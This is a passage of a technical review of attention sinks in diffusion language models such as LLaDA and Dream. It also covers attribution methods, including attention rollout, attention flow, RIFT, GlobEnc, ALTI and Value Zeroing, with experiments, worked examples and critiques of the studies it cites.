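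Sinks tend to form on tokens with little meaning of their own. Rulli and colleagues counted sinks in 30 generated texts of 128 tokens each. In LLaDA, 37% of sinks were on a whitespace token, 37% on [MASK] and 5% on full stops. In Dream, 32% were on [MASK] and 9% on the whitespace token. MMaDA's sinks were spread over whitespace, [MASK] and markers from the chat format, and 7% were on "istant", a fragment of the word "assistant" in the prompt template.

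The figures for [MASK] are weak evidence that sinks favor it. A decoder that fills 128 positions in 128 steps has, on average, about half of them still masked, so many sinks would fall on [MASK] even if they were placed at random among answer positions. The whitespace token is far rarer in ordinary text, so its 37% share in LLaDA suggests a real preference.

Dai and colleagues agree that most sinks are on structural tokens, but they put the share on [MASK] at only about 2%. Averaging over heads first may remove sinks that only a few heads share, and prompts filled with documents contain proportionally fewer masks. Either could contribute to the gap, but a difference this large means the share depends heavily on how researchers count sinks.

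### What happens when sinks are masked

Rulli and colleagues tested whether models need their sinks by blocking attention to them during generation. At each step, they used the previous step's attention map to find the top 1, 5 or 10 sinks in every head and layer, then set the scores for those positions to minus infinity before the softmax. The table shows the resulting accuracy on GSM8K.

| Sinks masked | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
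|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Dream-7B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| MMaDA-8B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Masking one sink cut Llama's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 0.66 to zero. The diffusion models' scores stayed within their margins of error with one or five sinks masked. With ten masked, only MMaDA's score clearly fell, from 0.16 to 0.09.

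Rulli and colleagues conclude that diffusion models are robust to losing their sinks. Their results support this for one or five sinks, but less clearly than the paper's text suggests. They write that masking one sink causes a loss of under 1% in all three diffusion models, but Dream lost three points on GSM8K, with a margin of error of about one point. With ten sinks masked, LLaDA lost 21 points, more than a quarter of its accuracy.

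The comparison with Llama is also uneven. Rulli and colleagues removed the positions that received the most attention from the whole sequence in the diffusion models, but in Llama they removed those that received the most attention from the last token, which Llama uses to predict the next word. In many heads the most-attended position will be the start marker, but in a head that copies a number from the question, it could be the number itself. The Llama test may therefore have removed needed content along with the sinks. Earlier studies also found that autoregressive models depend on their sinks, so the direction of the result is probably right, but the size of the gap is less certain.

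Masking a sink also scales up the contributions of the other positions, because the softmax redistributes the sink's attention among them. If a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a near-zero value vector, it adds little to the head's output, but masking it multiplies every other contribution by five. If the sink's weight is only 0.2, the factor is 1.25. Sinks absorb more attention in Llama than in LLaDA or Dream, so masking them probably disrupts Llama's heads more, even if the sinks in all three models hold no useful information.

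Llama's collapse is therefore poor evidence that its answers depend on the content of the first token. It shows that Llama needs somewhere to put unused attention. Testing whether an answer depends on the content of a position requires changing the token there while leaving the attention free to adjust.

Rulli and colleagues propose that diffusion models tolerate sink masking because they commit only the predictions they are most confident about. If masking a sink makes some predictions less certain, the decoder can leave those positions for later. This explanation is plausible but untested. They also didn't mask the same number of randomly chosen positions, which would have shown whether sinks matter more than other tokens.

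*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) did include that comparison, in text-to-image models. On 553 prompts, Wu and Summa masked the most-attended position in each head at each denoising step of Stable Diffusion 3. In the layer with the strongest sinks, that position had received about 9.5% of the attention. The images still matched their prompts as well as before, and a model trained on human preferences rated them no lower. But masking these positions changed the images about six times as much as masking random ones did.

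A sink can thus affect an output without being necessary for a good one. The same could be true of LLaDA. GSM8K accuracy measures only whether the final answer is correct, so it would not change if removing a sink led the model to the same answer in quite different words.

### Adding a sink and discounting sinks

*One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2026) compared 10,000 sink tokens with 10,000 ordinary tokens in each of two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. In LLaDA, the value vectors of sinks had an average norm of 2.36, compared with 7.60 for ordinary tokens. In Dream, the averages were 3.15 and 7.79. Raw attention therefore overstates a typical sink's contribution in LLaDA about threefold, relative to an ordinary token with the same attention weight. But a sink with a very large weight can still add more to a head's output than any other single position.

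Zhang and colleagues thought that sinks moving between steps might make generation less stable, so they gave the model a permanent sink. They put an extra token in front of the text and changed the attention rules so that this token attends only to itself while every other position can attend to it, as happens with the first token under a causal mask. The extra token's vector is the same for every text and every denoising step, so it can't pass on any information about the input, however much attention it receives.

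Training a 0.5-billion-parameter diffusion model, initialized from Qwen2.5, with the extra token rather than without it raised accuracy from 44.7% to 55.5% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 46.9% to 49.2% on GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, these gains shrank to 2.7 and 0.7 points, and scores on two of the eight benchmarks fell slightly. Putting the token at the end of the text worked about as well as putting it at the front, so the sink's position seems to matter little as long as it is fixed and visible to all tokens.

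A dedicated sink would also make attribution easier, because an analyst could drop its column without losing information about the text. LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B don't have one, and the experiments don't show whether a dedicated sink would work as well in models of their size.

In *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) used sinks to decide which of a model's parameters to remove. Common pruning methods keep the parameters that respond most strongly to a set of sample texts. Myrzakhan and colleagues first reduced the contribution of sink positions to those responses, arguing that sinks in diffusion models are unstable and therefore dispensable.

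The benefit was small. With half of LLaDA's parameters removed, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 52.70 to 53.18 with one pruning method and from 52.34 to 52.36 with another. The method also doesn't fully match its rationale, which is that unstable sinks are dispensable. It averages each position's sink score over many denoising steps and discounts the positions with the highest averages, so it discounts a position most if it is a sink at every step and hardly at all if it is a sink at a tenth of them. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether unstable sinks in particular are dispensable.

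### Moving sinks and stable attention patterns

In *Beyond Fully Random Masking*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict the work on moving sinks. They averaged attention across the heads in the final layer of Dream-7B as the model solved mathematics problems. Most tokens attended to themselves, their neighbours and a few positions that drew attention from many tokens, and each token kept attending to largely the same positions throughout the run. The patterns in LLaDA-8B were similar. The evidence is a set of plots for randomly selected steps and tokens, and the paper gives no measure of how stable the patterns are.

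Averaging over heads can hide a sink's movement. If a sink takes a weight of 0.6 in one of LLaDA's 32 heads and then moves, the averaged column changes by less than 0.02. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Dai and colleagues also averaged over heads and still saw the high columns drift. Myrzakhan and colleagues summed the attention from every layer and head, and still found that sink positions varied far more over a run in LLaDA and Dream than in Llama and Qwen.

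The choice of layer explains more, because Rulli and colleagues found the movement in Dream mainly in early layers, and the clearest drift that Dai and colleagues report is in LLaDA's first layer. A stable final layer is compatible with both findings. It fits less well with the heads deep in LLaDA where masked and revealed positions use separate sinks, since each position should switch sinks when the decoder commits its token.

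The studies also measured different things. Deng and colleagues looked at whole rows of attention, while Myrzakhan and colleagues tracked the average position of the sinks, weighted by the attention each receives. That average can change a lot even when the attention map barely changes. Suppose position 10 is always a sink and position 200, with nearly as much attention, hovers around the threshold for counting as a sink. Each time position 200 crosses the threshold, the average jumps between 10 and about 105.

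Most of the disagreement can be resolved, because the broad pattern of attention in the final layer may well be stable while individual sinks move, especially in earlier layers and single heads. Resolving the rest would require numerically comparing the attention matrices from successive steps for each layer and head.

### What a high column says about influence

A column of high weights in the attention matrix shows that many positions attend to the same token. This is weak evidence that the token influences the output, because the same pattern appears when many heads have no useful token to attend to. A column with a high weight in one row and low weights in the others is more worth investigating, since a sink would receive attention from most rows.

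Deng and colleagues nevertheless use a token's column total in the final layer as its "influence score". During fine-tuning, they give tokens with high scores more weight in the loss. Used alone, this weighting raised Dream's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 51.7% to 52.4%, while random weights gave 51.9%. The score may be slightly useful for training, but the half-point advantage over random weights doesn't show that it measures influence, and a sink would score highly whatever it contributed.

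They also used attention to choose which token to commit next, preferring masked positions that attend most to revealed tokens. With an answer length of 512, this raised LLaDA's accuracy on the same problems from 16.1% to 32.7%. But LLaDA scored 38.3% under the decoding settings of their main experiments, so the 16.1% baseline was unusually low. That baseline committed the most confident predictions first, without blocks. In tests by Nie and colleagues, this approach filled LLaDA's answers with end-of-text tokens, so part of the gain may come from avoiding that failure.

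Removing sinks from an attribution takes more care in a diffusion model than in a causal one, because the sinks can move between denoising steps. In one head of Dream-7B, the sink was at the far right at step 32 and near the centre at step 33. The analyst therefore has to find the sinks again for every step, layer and head.

Deleting the sinks' columns risks discarding useful information, because a sink in a bidirectional model can attend to the rest of the text and its vector may contain information that other positions use. Rulli and colleagues leave open what the sinks at later positions store. Despite this risk, *DAWN* (2026), a method for faster decoding, removes sinks before using attention to estimate which masked positions depend on one another.

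## Combining attention across layers, and why the mask changes the answer

Because each layer mixes information from different tokens, tracing a prediction back to the input words requires combining the attention weights of all the layers. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to do this, attention rollout and attention flow, and tested both on encoders without a causal mask. Researchers now also use them on left-to-right models, where the mask alone raises the scores of tokens near the start of the text.

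### Attention rollout and attention flow

Rollout treats each attention weight as a proportion. If "loans" takes 40% of its information from "approved", and "approved" took 50% of its own from "bank" one layer earlier, then 20% of the information at "loans" came from "bank" by this route. Rollout computes such a product for every route between two positions and adds the products up. In practice this takes three steps:

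1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer to get one matrix A.
2. Add the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection, and halve the result. Every row of R = ½(A + I) still sums to one.
3. Multiply the matrices of all L layers: $P = R^{(L)} R^{(L-1)} \cdots R^{(1)}$.

The entry P_ts is the score of input token s for output position t, and each row of P sums to one. The factor of one half in step 2 is a convention that treats attention and the residual connection as contributing equally in every layer, even if their actual contributions differ.

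Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each entry of R as the capacity of a pipe. The score of token s is the largest amount that can flow from s at the input to t at the output without exceeding any capacity. A route with capacities of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2 to rollout but can carry 0.4 in attention flow, because only the narrowest pipe limits the flow. Routes that share a pipe also share its capacity, so adding up what each could carry alone can overstate the total, and finding the true maximum requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

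### Tests on encoders

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow, as well as raw attention, by blanking out each token. Their six-layer encoder predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They used the scores for [CLS], the position from which the model makes its prediction. The table gives the average Spearman correlation over 2,000 test sentences for scores calculated up to a given layer.

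| Correlation with blanking | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, both methods agree with the experiment far better than that layer's raw weights do. But the first layer's raw weights agree about as well, so combining six layers adds almost nothing on this measure. When the comparison is with gradients instead, rollout reaches 0.54 at the last layer and first-layer weights reach 0.53, while flow is somewhat ahead at 0.61.

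In layer 1 (the first column), rollout differs from raw attention only because the identity matrix adds to the weight that [CLS] gives itself. This change alone lowers the correlation from 0.69 to 0.32.

The results for BERT models are much weaker. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 100 film-review sentences. The last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. For BERT itself, they showed only two sentences, each with a masked pronoun. In "Mary convinced John of [MASK] love", flow gave more weight to the person who matched BERT's prediction, and rollout did not. These examples are the closest to a masked diffusion model, where the reading position also holds [MASK], but two sentences are too few to show which method is better.

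In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) ran a larger comparison on encoders that classify reviews and news articles. They masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class. A larger fall means that the tokens a method scored highest mattered more to the prediction.

| Average fall in probability | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
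|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Attention flow | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Flow with weights × gradients | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, and on the same four when Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the lowest-scoring tokens instead. Flow did better than raw attention on four of the five. The good results for rollout come from one small model on one grammatical task, and they did not carry over to ordinary classifiers.

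The last row is the best version of generalized attention flow. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, averages over heads with negative values set to zero, and then solves the same flow problem. The row above uses the same procedure with plain weights, so the improvement must come from the gradients. The method beat integrated gradients, a standard technique that doesn't use attention, by only 0.005 on both Amazon and AG News, and two other methods beat it on Yelp.

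Generalized attention flow also gives each token a unique score, which maximum flow alone does not guarantee. Suppose one position attends to two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, and the next layer attends to that position with a weight of 0.5. At most 0.5 can flow from the two tokens combined, and any split between them is a maximum flow, so their individual scores are arbitrary. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a log barrier, a term that penalises flows close to their limits and leaves a single solution. They prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, which divide a group's total among its members according to each member's average contribution.

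The ambiguity arises only when all tokens send their flow at once. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, compute a separate maximum for each token, which gives both tokens 0.5 in the example. They note that these scores are also Shapley values, though trivially. In either version, the payoff being divided is flow through a network of attention weights, so the proof doesn't show that a token's score matches its effect on the prediction.

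### Counting routes

Both methods combine many routes, and the mask decides how many there are. Under a causal mask, a route from s to t can never move back towards the start of the text. It has to cover t − s positions in L layers, and the number of ways to divide that distance among the layers is

$$N_{\text{causal}}(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

In a model with 28 layers, a token has one route to itself, 28 routes to the next position, and about 3 × 10²⁷ to the position 100 places later.

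With bidirectional attention, a route can pass through any of the T positions after each layer except the last, where it must be at t. That leaves L − 1 free choices:

$$N_{\text{bidirectional}}(s,t) = T^{L-1}$$

Neither s nor t appears in this formula, so every pair of positions has the same number of routes.

A token with more routes to the output has more opportunity to influence it. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the last position's sensitivity to an input token can't exceed a constant times the sum of the weighted routes between them. This is only an upper limit, so a token with many routes may still have little effect.

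The smallest useful example has three tokens, two layers and uniform attention, meaning that each position divides its attention equally among the positions it may read. Under a causal mask, each layer has the matrix

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rollout scores for token 3 are the third row of R². For token 1, that entry adds up three routes, which pass through position 1, 2 or 3 after the first layer:

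$$\frac16 \cdot 1 + \frac16 \cdot \frac14 + \frac23 \cdot \frac16 = \frac{12+3+8}{72} = \frac{23}{72}$$

The same calculation gives 17/72 for token 2 and 32/72 for token 3. With bidirectional attention, every diagonal entry of R is 2/3 and every other entry is 1/6, so the third row of R² is 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50.

| Reading position: token 3 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, causal | 3 | 2 | 1 |
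| Routes, bidirectional | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rollout, causal | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Rollout, bidirectional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Flow, causal | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Flow, bidirectional | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Token 3 attends equally to tokens 1 and 2 in both layers, but under the causal mask, token 1 scores higher than token 2 in both rollout and flow. This difference comes entirely from which tokens the mask lets the other positions attend to. Token 3 itself scores highest because the residual connection carries its vector through both layers.

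### What happens in deep networks

With 12 layers instead of two, the causal rollout scores for token 3 become 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01, and the bidirectional ones become 0.33 each. In both cases, the reading position's own token no longer has an advantage.

Each extra layer multiplies the product by another matrix whose rows sum to one, so every new row is a weighted average of the old rows. Repeated averaging makes the rows more alike. Under a causal mask, the first token reads only itself, so the first row stays the same and all the other rows move towards it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the product of causal attention matrices converges to a matrix with all its weight on the first token, if the model's query, key and value matrices stay within certain bounds. The product still converges this way, but more slowly, when each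 position can read only a short window of recent tokens.

Wu and colleagues left the residual connection out of their proof. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds it, giving attention a share λ and the residual connection a share 1 − λ in each layer. In an infinitely deep network, each token keeps some weight on itself if the attention shares of all the layers add up to a finite total. Otherwise, all the weight ends up on the first token. Rollout fixes the attention share at ½, which makes the total infinite, so the residual connection slows the collapse onto the first token but can't prevent it.

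Without a causal mask, no row is fixed in advance, and the row they all converge to depends on which columns receive the most attention. Suppose that in a three-token sequence, every position in every layer gives a weight of 0.8 to token 2, an attention sink, and 0.1 to each of the other two. After two layers, the rollout scores for token 3 are 0.075, 0.60 and 0.325. After 12 layers, they are 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, and the rows for tokens 1 and 2 contain the same scores. A rollout map would show the sink and almost nothing about which tokens a particular position attended to. Since Rulli and colleagues found that sinks move between denoising steps in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, the column that dominates the map may change too.

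Suppose next that all positions in a layer share the same attention row, but that this row, π_ℓ, differs from layer to layer. Multiplying out the matrices gives

$$P_{t\cdot} = \frac12 \pi_1 + \frac14 \pi_2 + \dots + \frac{1}{2^L}\pi_L + \frac{1}{2^L} e_t$$

where e_t puts all its weight on position t. The first layer supplies half of the result, and the last of LLaDA's 32 layers supplies less than a billionth. Real attention rows differ within a layer, so the imbalance will be smaller, but strong sinks push a model in this direction. That would be a serious drawback in diffusion models. Dai and colleagues found that the heads that attend most to the relevant passage during answering are mainly in the middle and deeper layers, which count least here.

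Dai and colleagues also applied a variant of rollout to questions with ten retrieved documents, moving the one that held the answer between the first, fifth and tenth places. In LLaDA and Dream, the highest scores moved with it, while in Llama and Qwen they stayed on the start marker. So a product over all the layers of a diffusion model can still reflect content. This doesn't conflict with the tendency of rows to become identical, because a row that all positions share can still put most of its weight on the relevant document. Showing that the answer in particular depended on the document would require comparing the answer's rows with those of other positions.

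The contrast with Llama and Qwen is harder to interpret. The variant rescales the columns of the attention matrices instead of the rows, and averages scores over the tokens in each region. The start marker is a region of one token, so it can have the highest average even if a document of a hundred tokens receives more in total. Dai and colleagues did not check the scores against the effects of changing the input.

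### Block-causal masks

A block-causal mask, which lets a position attend to its own block and all earlier ones, gives results between those of the causal and bidirectional masks. The next table shows rollout scores for "loans" in "The bank approved loans", assuming uniform attention. The block-causal mask divides the sentence into two blocks of two tokens.

| Reading position: "loans" | The | bank | approved | loans |
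|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, 2 layers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Block-causal, 2 layers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Bidirectional, 2 layers | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Causal, 12 layers | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Block-causal, 12 layers | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bidirectional, 12 layers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the block-causal case, the weight accumulates on the first block. Every position can attend to that block, but its tokens can attend only within it, so weight that enters the block stays there. The mask treats the block's two tokens equally, but if one is an attention sink, it could take most of the weight.

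The closest proved result is for prefix masks, where every position can read the first K tokens and those tokens can all read one another. Wu and colleagues showed that the weight converges on these K tokens and that each keeps at least some fixed share. If the prefix covers the whole text, attention is bidirectional and no token loses all its weight.

Rollout therefore depends on how a diffusion model uses blocks. LLaDA fills its answers block by block but has no causal mask, so the first block has no built-in advantage. DiffusionGemma reads finished text under a causal mask, which should again concentrate the weight on the first token, even when the reading position is in a block with bidirectional attention.

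### Real position bias

A score that favours early tokens is misleading only if those tokens don't have more influence, and in causal models they often do. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones that ended in a zero. From about 300 digits on, it began to answer "one". It did much better when the zero was at the start and the question was about the first digit. Position was not the only cause, since a hint to check carefully also helped, as did alternating ones and zeros.

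Some of this bias exists before training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, points out that a model with random weights has nearly uniform attention, so the uniform examples above describe it fairly well. Chowdhury derived the rollout scores for this case and found a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with gradients in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. Influence was high at the start of the text, low in the middle and high at the last token, whose own vector the residual connection preserves. Training added sharp peaks at boundaries between documents but kept the overall U shape.

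Herasimchyk and colleagues compared average gradients with three versions of rollout in ten trained causal models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured the gap between two profiles by how far weight would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. The average gap was 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with the residual connection given its usual weight of one half, and 0.09 when they estimated attention's share in each layer from the sizes of the model's vectors.

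Rollout's usual residual share of one half is therefore a poor choice for causal models. It puts nearly all the weight on the first token, while measured influence is spread over both ends of the text. Better shares correct the average profile, but that is little evidence that the attributions are right for individual texts. Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts, and for some models they removed the content-dependent part of attention. Their method predicts how much the tenth token matters in general, but a user who wants an attribution usually needs to know which words mattered for a particular answer.

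There is much less evidence on position bias in bidirectional models. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks to find a matching item in a list, using training data in which the match was always first or last. Without position encodings, the network with a causal mask learned to favour the first item much more than the network without a mask did. With position encodings, both networks learned to favour the two ends of the list. A model without the mask therefore lacks a built-in preference for the first item, but it can still learn a position bias from its data.

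### Following a single route

If adding up many weak routes is what makes rollout and flow favour early tokens, an alternative is to score only the best route. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, treat the network as an electrical circuit in which each entry of R is a conductance, so that its inverse is a resistance. A route has one connection per layer, and its resistance is the sum of theirs. The score is the inverse of the lowest resistance of any route from s to t:

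$$\text{RIFT}(s) = \left(\min_{\text{routes } s \to t} \; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{R^{(\ell)}_{j_\ell j_{\ell-1}}}\right)^{-1}$$

where j_ℓ is the route's position after layer ℓ. One weak connection is enough to spoil a route, since an entry of 0.01 adds 100 to the resistance, while staying at the same position for a layer adds between 1 and 2.

The number of routes is far too large to check one by one, but a standard shortest-path method finds the best route for every source token at once:

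1. Start after the last layer, with a cost of zero at the answer position t and an infinite cost everywhere else.
2. Go down one layer. For each position j, look at every position i that may read j, add the resistance of that connection to the cost of i, and keep the smallest sum as the cost of j.
3. Repeat down to the input. The inverse of each token's final cost is its score.

In the three-token example, the scores for token 3 are 0.14, 0.14 and 0.33 under a causal mask and 0.13, 0.13 and 0.33 without one. The mask hardly changes these scores because an extra route raises a token's score only if it is better than the token's current best route.

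Jin and colleagues tested the method on 576 prompts with three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, all autoregressive. Most prompts gave a list of records such as "river: M" and asked for a letter. The model had to look up the letter directly, find it through an intermediate word, or recall the first of two conflicting values. The other 128 prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. For 12 words in each prompt, they twice substituted a random word of the same kind, measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed, and averaged the size of the two changes.

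| Spearman correlation with replacement | Prompts | RIFT | Token distance | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two-step lookup | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| SQuAD | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Token distance ranks words by how close they are to the answer. Across nine combinations of model and prompt type, RIFT's correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, and it led the other three scores by 0.23 to 0.88. These correlations are high given that two different replacements of the same word agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71. Jin and colleagues fixed the method and the criteria for success before measuring any of these effects, and RIFT won all 27 planned comparisons.

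In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the words exactly from earliest to latest. The mask can produce this order because flow from token s can enter the answer position t only from positions between s and t. The flow therefore can't exceed the sum of the last layer's capacities over that range. Moving s one place earlier adds a term to the sum, regardless of the text. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, the flow exactly equaled this limit.

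Rollout also mainly measured position. In the two smaller Qwen3 models, it gave higher scores to words near the answer when Jin and colleagues used only the first two layers (a correlation of 0.59 with closeness), and to early words when they used all 28 (−0.66). The replacement effects had almost no relation to position. This does not contradict the U-shaped profiles, because those peak at the start marker and the last token, and Jin and colleagues sampled only words from the records and paragraphs.

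They did not test versions of rollout and flow that correct for position. Abnar and Zuidema had recommended this correction for causal models, based on how many tokens each position can read. Metzger and colleagues designed one for flow, intended to give every token the same score when all capacities are equal. But their published divisor is the same for every source token, so it can't change the ranking. Dividing by the number of positions from s to t would meet their condition, at least in a network with two or more layers.

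RIFT's advantage also comes less from tracing routes than its design suggests. For the word that held the answer, the best route in at least 94% of prompts stayed at that word for several layers, jumped once to the answer position and stayed there. Much of the score therefore depends on one direct attention weight. Scoring each word by the highest attention weight it receives from the answer position in any layer did worse than RIFT by 0.03 to 0.20. For analysing a causal model, this simple maximum is probably a better starting point than rollout.

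Much of the correlation also comes from separating relevant words from filler. In the record tasks, a score that only marked the words of the relevant records would have had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the other words, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, though replacement effects there were small and noisy. The prompts were short, at most 307 tokens, and every answer was a single token.

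### What carries over to bidirectional models

Jin and colleagues tested no bidirectional model, so their results aren't direct evidence about BERT or LLaDA. The algorithm would work without a causal mask, since step 2 would consider every position instead of only later ones. But it might outperform rollout by less, because part of its advantage comes from avoiding a bias towards early tokens caused by the mask.

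Attention flow would probably fail in a different way. Without a mask, the capacities into the answer position add up to 1 for every source token, so that limit no longer favours early tokens. The flow out of source token s can't exceed ½(1 + the column total of s in the first layer). If these two limits determine the flow in a deep network, attention flow ranks tokens by the total attention they receive from all positions in the first layer. The ranking would then be the same whichever masked position the user asked about.

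Sinks are also a problem for the single-route method. If the answer position gives a sink a large weight in any layer, the sink has a low-resistance route and scores highly, even if its value vector is close to zero. Jin and colleagues scored only words from the records, paragraphs and filler text, so their test couldn't detect this. A test on LLaDA and Dream, where sinks can form anywhere in the text, would have to score sinks as well.

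## Adding value vectors and gradients to attention

Rollout, attention flow and single-route scores use only attention weights, so they can give a high score to a sink that contributes almost nothing. Researchers have tried two main fixes, mostly on BERT-style encoders. One replaces each weight with a measure of the vector the head takes from the source. The other uses gradients, which measure how strongly a chosen output responds to each weight or input.

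### GlobEnc

The norm of a weighted value vector describes only the output of one attention head. A BERT layer also adds the position's own vector through the residual connection, rescales the sum (layer normalisation), applies the feed-forward network, and then adds and rescales again. Kobayashi and colleagues extended their norm analysis to the first residual connection and normalisation in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). Normalisation is linear once the standard deviation of the full vector is known, so they could apply it to each source's contribution separately. They found that the context's share of a position's new vector is well below the one half assumed in rollout.

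Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, added the second normalisation. The contribution of position j to position i in one layer is

$$c_{i\leftarrow j} = g_2\Big(g_1\Big(\sum_{\text{heads}} A_{ij}\, f(h_j) + [i=j]\,h_i\Big)\Big)$$

where g₁ and g₂ are the two rescalings and [i = j] is 1 for the position itself and 0 for all others. GlobEnc puts the norm of this vector in place of the attention weight and multiplies the layers' matrices as rollout does. It needs one forward pass and gives each input token a positive score for each position. It leaves out the feed-forward network, which isn't linear.

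Modarressi and colleagues compared several versions with gradient × input, which multiplies each entry of a token's input vector by the derivative of the class score and takes the norm of the result. The table gives the Spearman correlations for BERT-base, fine-tuned to judge film reviews (SST-2), to decide whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and to detect hate speech (HateXplain).

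| Scores multiplied over all layers | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual share ½ (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms + residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms + residual + first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Norms + residual + both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding only the first normalisation makes the scores much worse than adding neither. Modarressi and colleagues found that the extreme entries in the two normalisations' learned scales tend to be opposites, and they speculate that the effects partly cancel when a method includes both. These correlations measure agreement with a gradient method, and GlobEnc does much worse in tests that change the input.

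### ALTI

ALTI, the method that Ferrando and colleagues proposed to deal with large contributions that cancel each other, measures how close each contribution is to the vector that the attention step produces. If T_ij is the contribution of j after the first normalisation and y_i is the full vector at i, the score is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ij}\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ik}\|_1)}$$

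The norm ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute values of a vector's entries, which makes it less sensitive to a few extreme entries than the Euclidean length. ALTI then multiplies the layers' matrices as rollout does, and it also needs only one forward pass.

Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (6, 0), (−5, 0) and (1, 2), which add up to (2, 2). Their lengths are 6, 5 and 2.2, so a norm-based method ranks the third token last. ALTI gives the third token the whole score and the other two zero, because the first two vectors lie further from (2, 2) than the origin does. ALTI's scores describe the result better, but they can understate a token's influence. Removing only the first token, which ALTI scores at zero, would change the output from (2, 2) to (−4, 2).

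### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes a small experiment inside each layer, called Value Zeroing:

1. Run the layer normally and store the output vector at each position.
2. Set the value vector of position j to zero in every head, leave the attention weights as they were, and run the rest of the layer again.
3. Score j for each position i by the cosine distance between the old and new output vectors, which is zero if they point the same way.

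The rerun covers the whole layer, including the feed-forward network. Keeping the attention weights fixed also avoids the redistribution of attention that masking a sink causes. A sink with a very short value vector gets a score near zero.

Value Zeroing reruns each layer once per source position, which takes about as much compute as n full forward passes for a text of n tokens. It then combines the layers with rollout, so it measures the effect on the next layer's vectors by intervention but only estimates the effect on the prediction.

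### Why an attribution needs a target

GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing explain the vector at a position. But the model computes every possible output's score from that vector, and a token can raise one score while lowering another.

In "The doctor's bank approved [MASK]", suppose "bank" adds 2 to the logit of "loans" (its score before the softmax) and subtracts 1 from the logit of "treatment", while "doctor" does the reverse. The contribution vectors, (2, −1) and (−1, 2), both have a length of about 2.2, so a method that reports lengths gives the two words equal scores. Those scores stay the same whether the user asks about "loans" or "treatment". A method that measures each word's effect on the logit of "loans" gives "bank" a score of 2 and "doctor" a score of −1.

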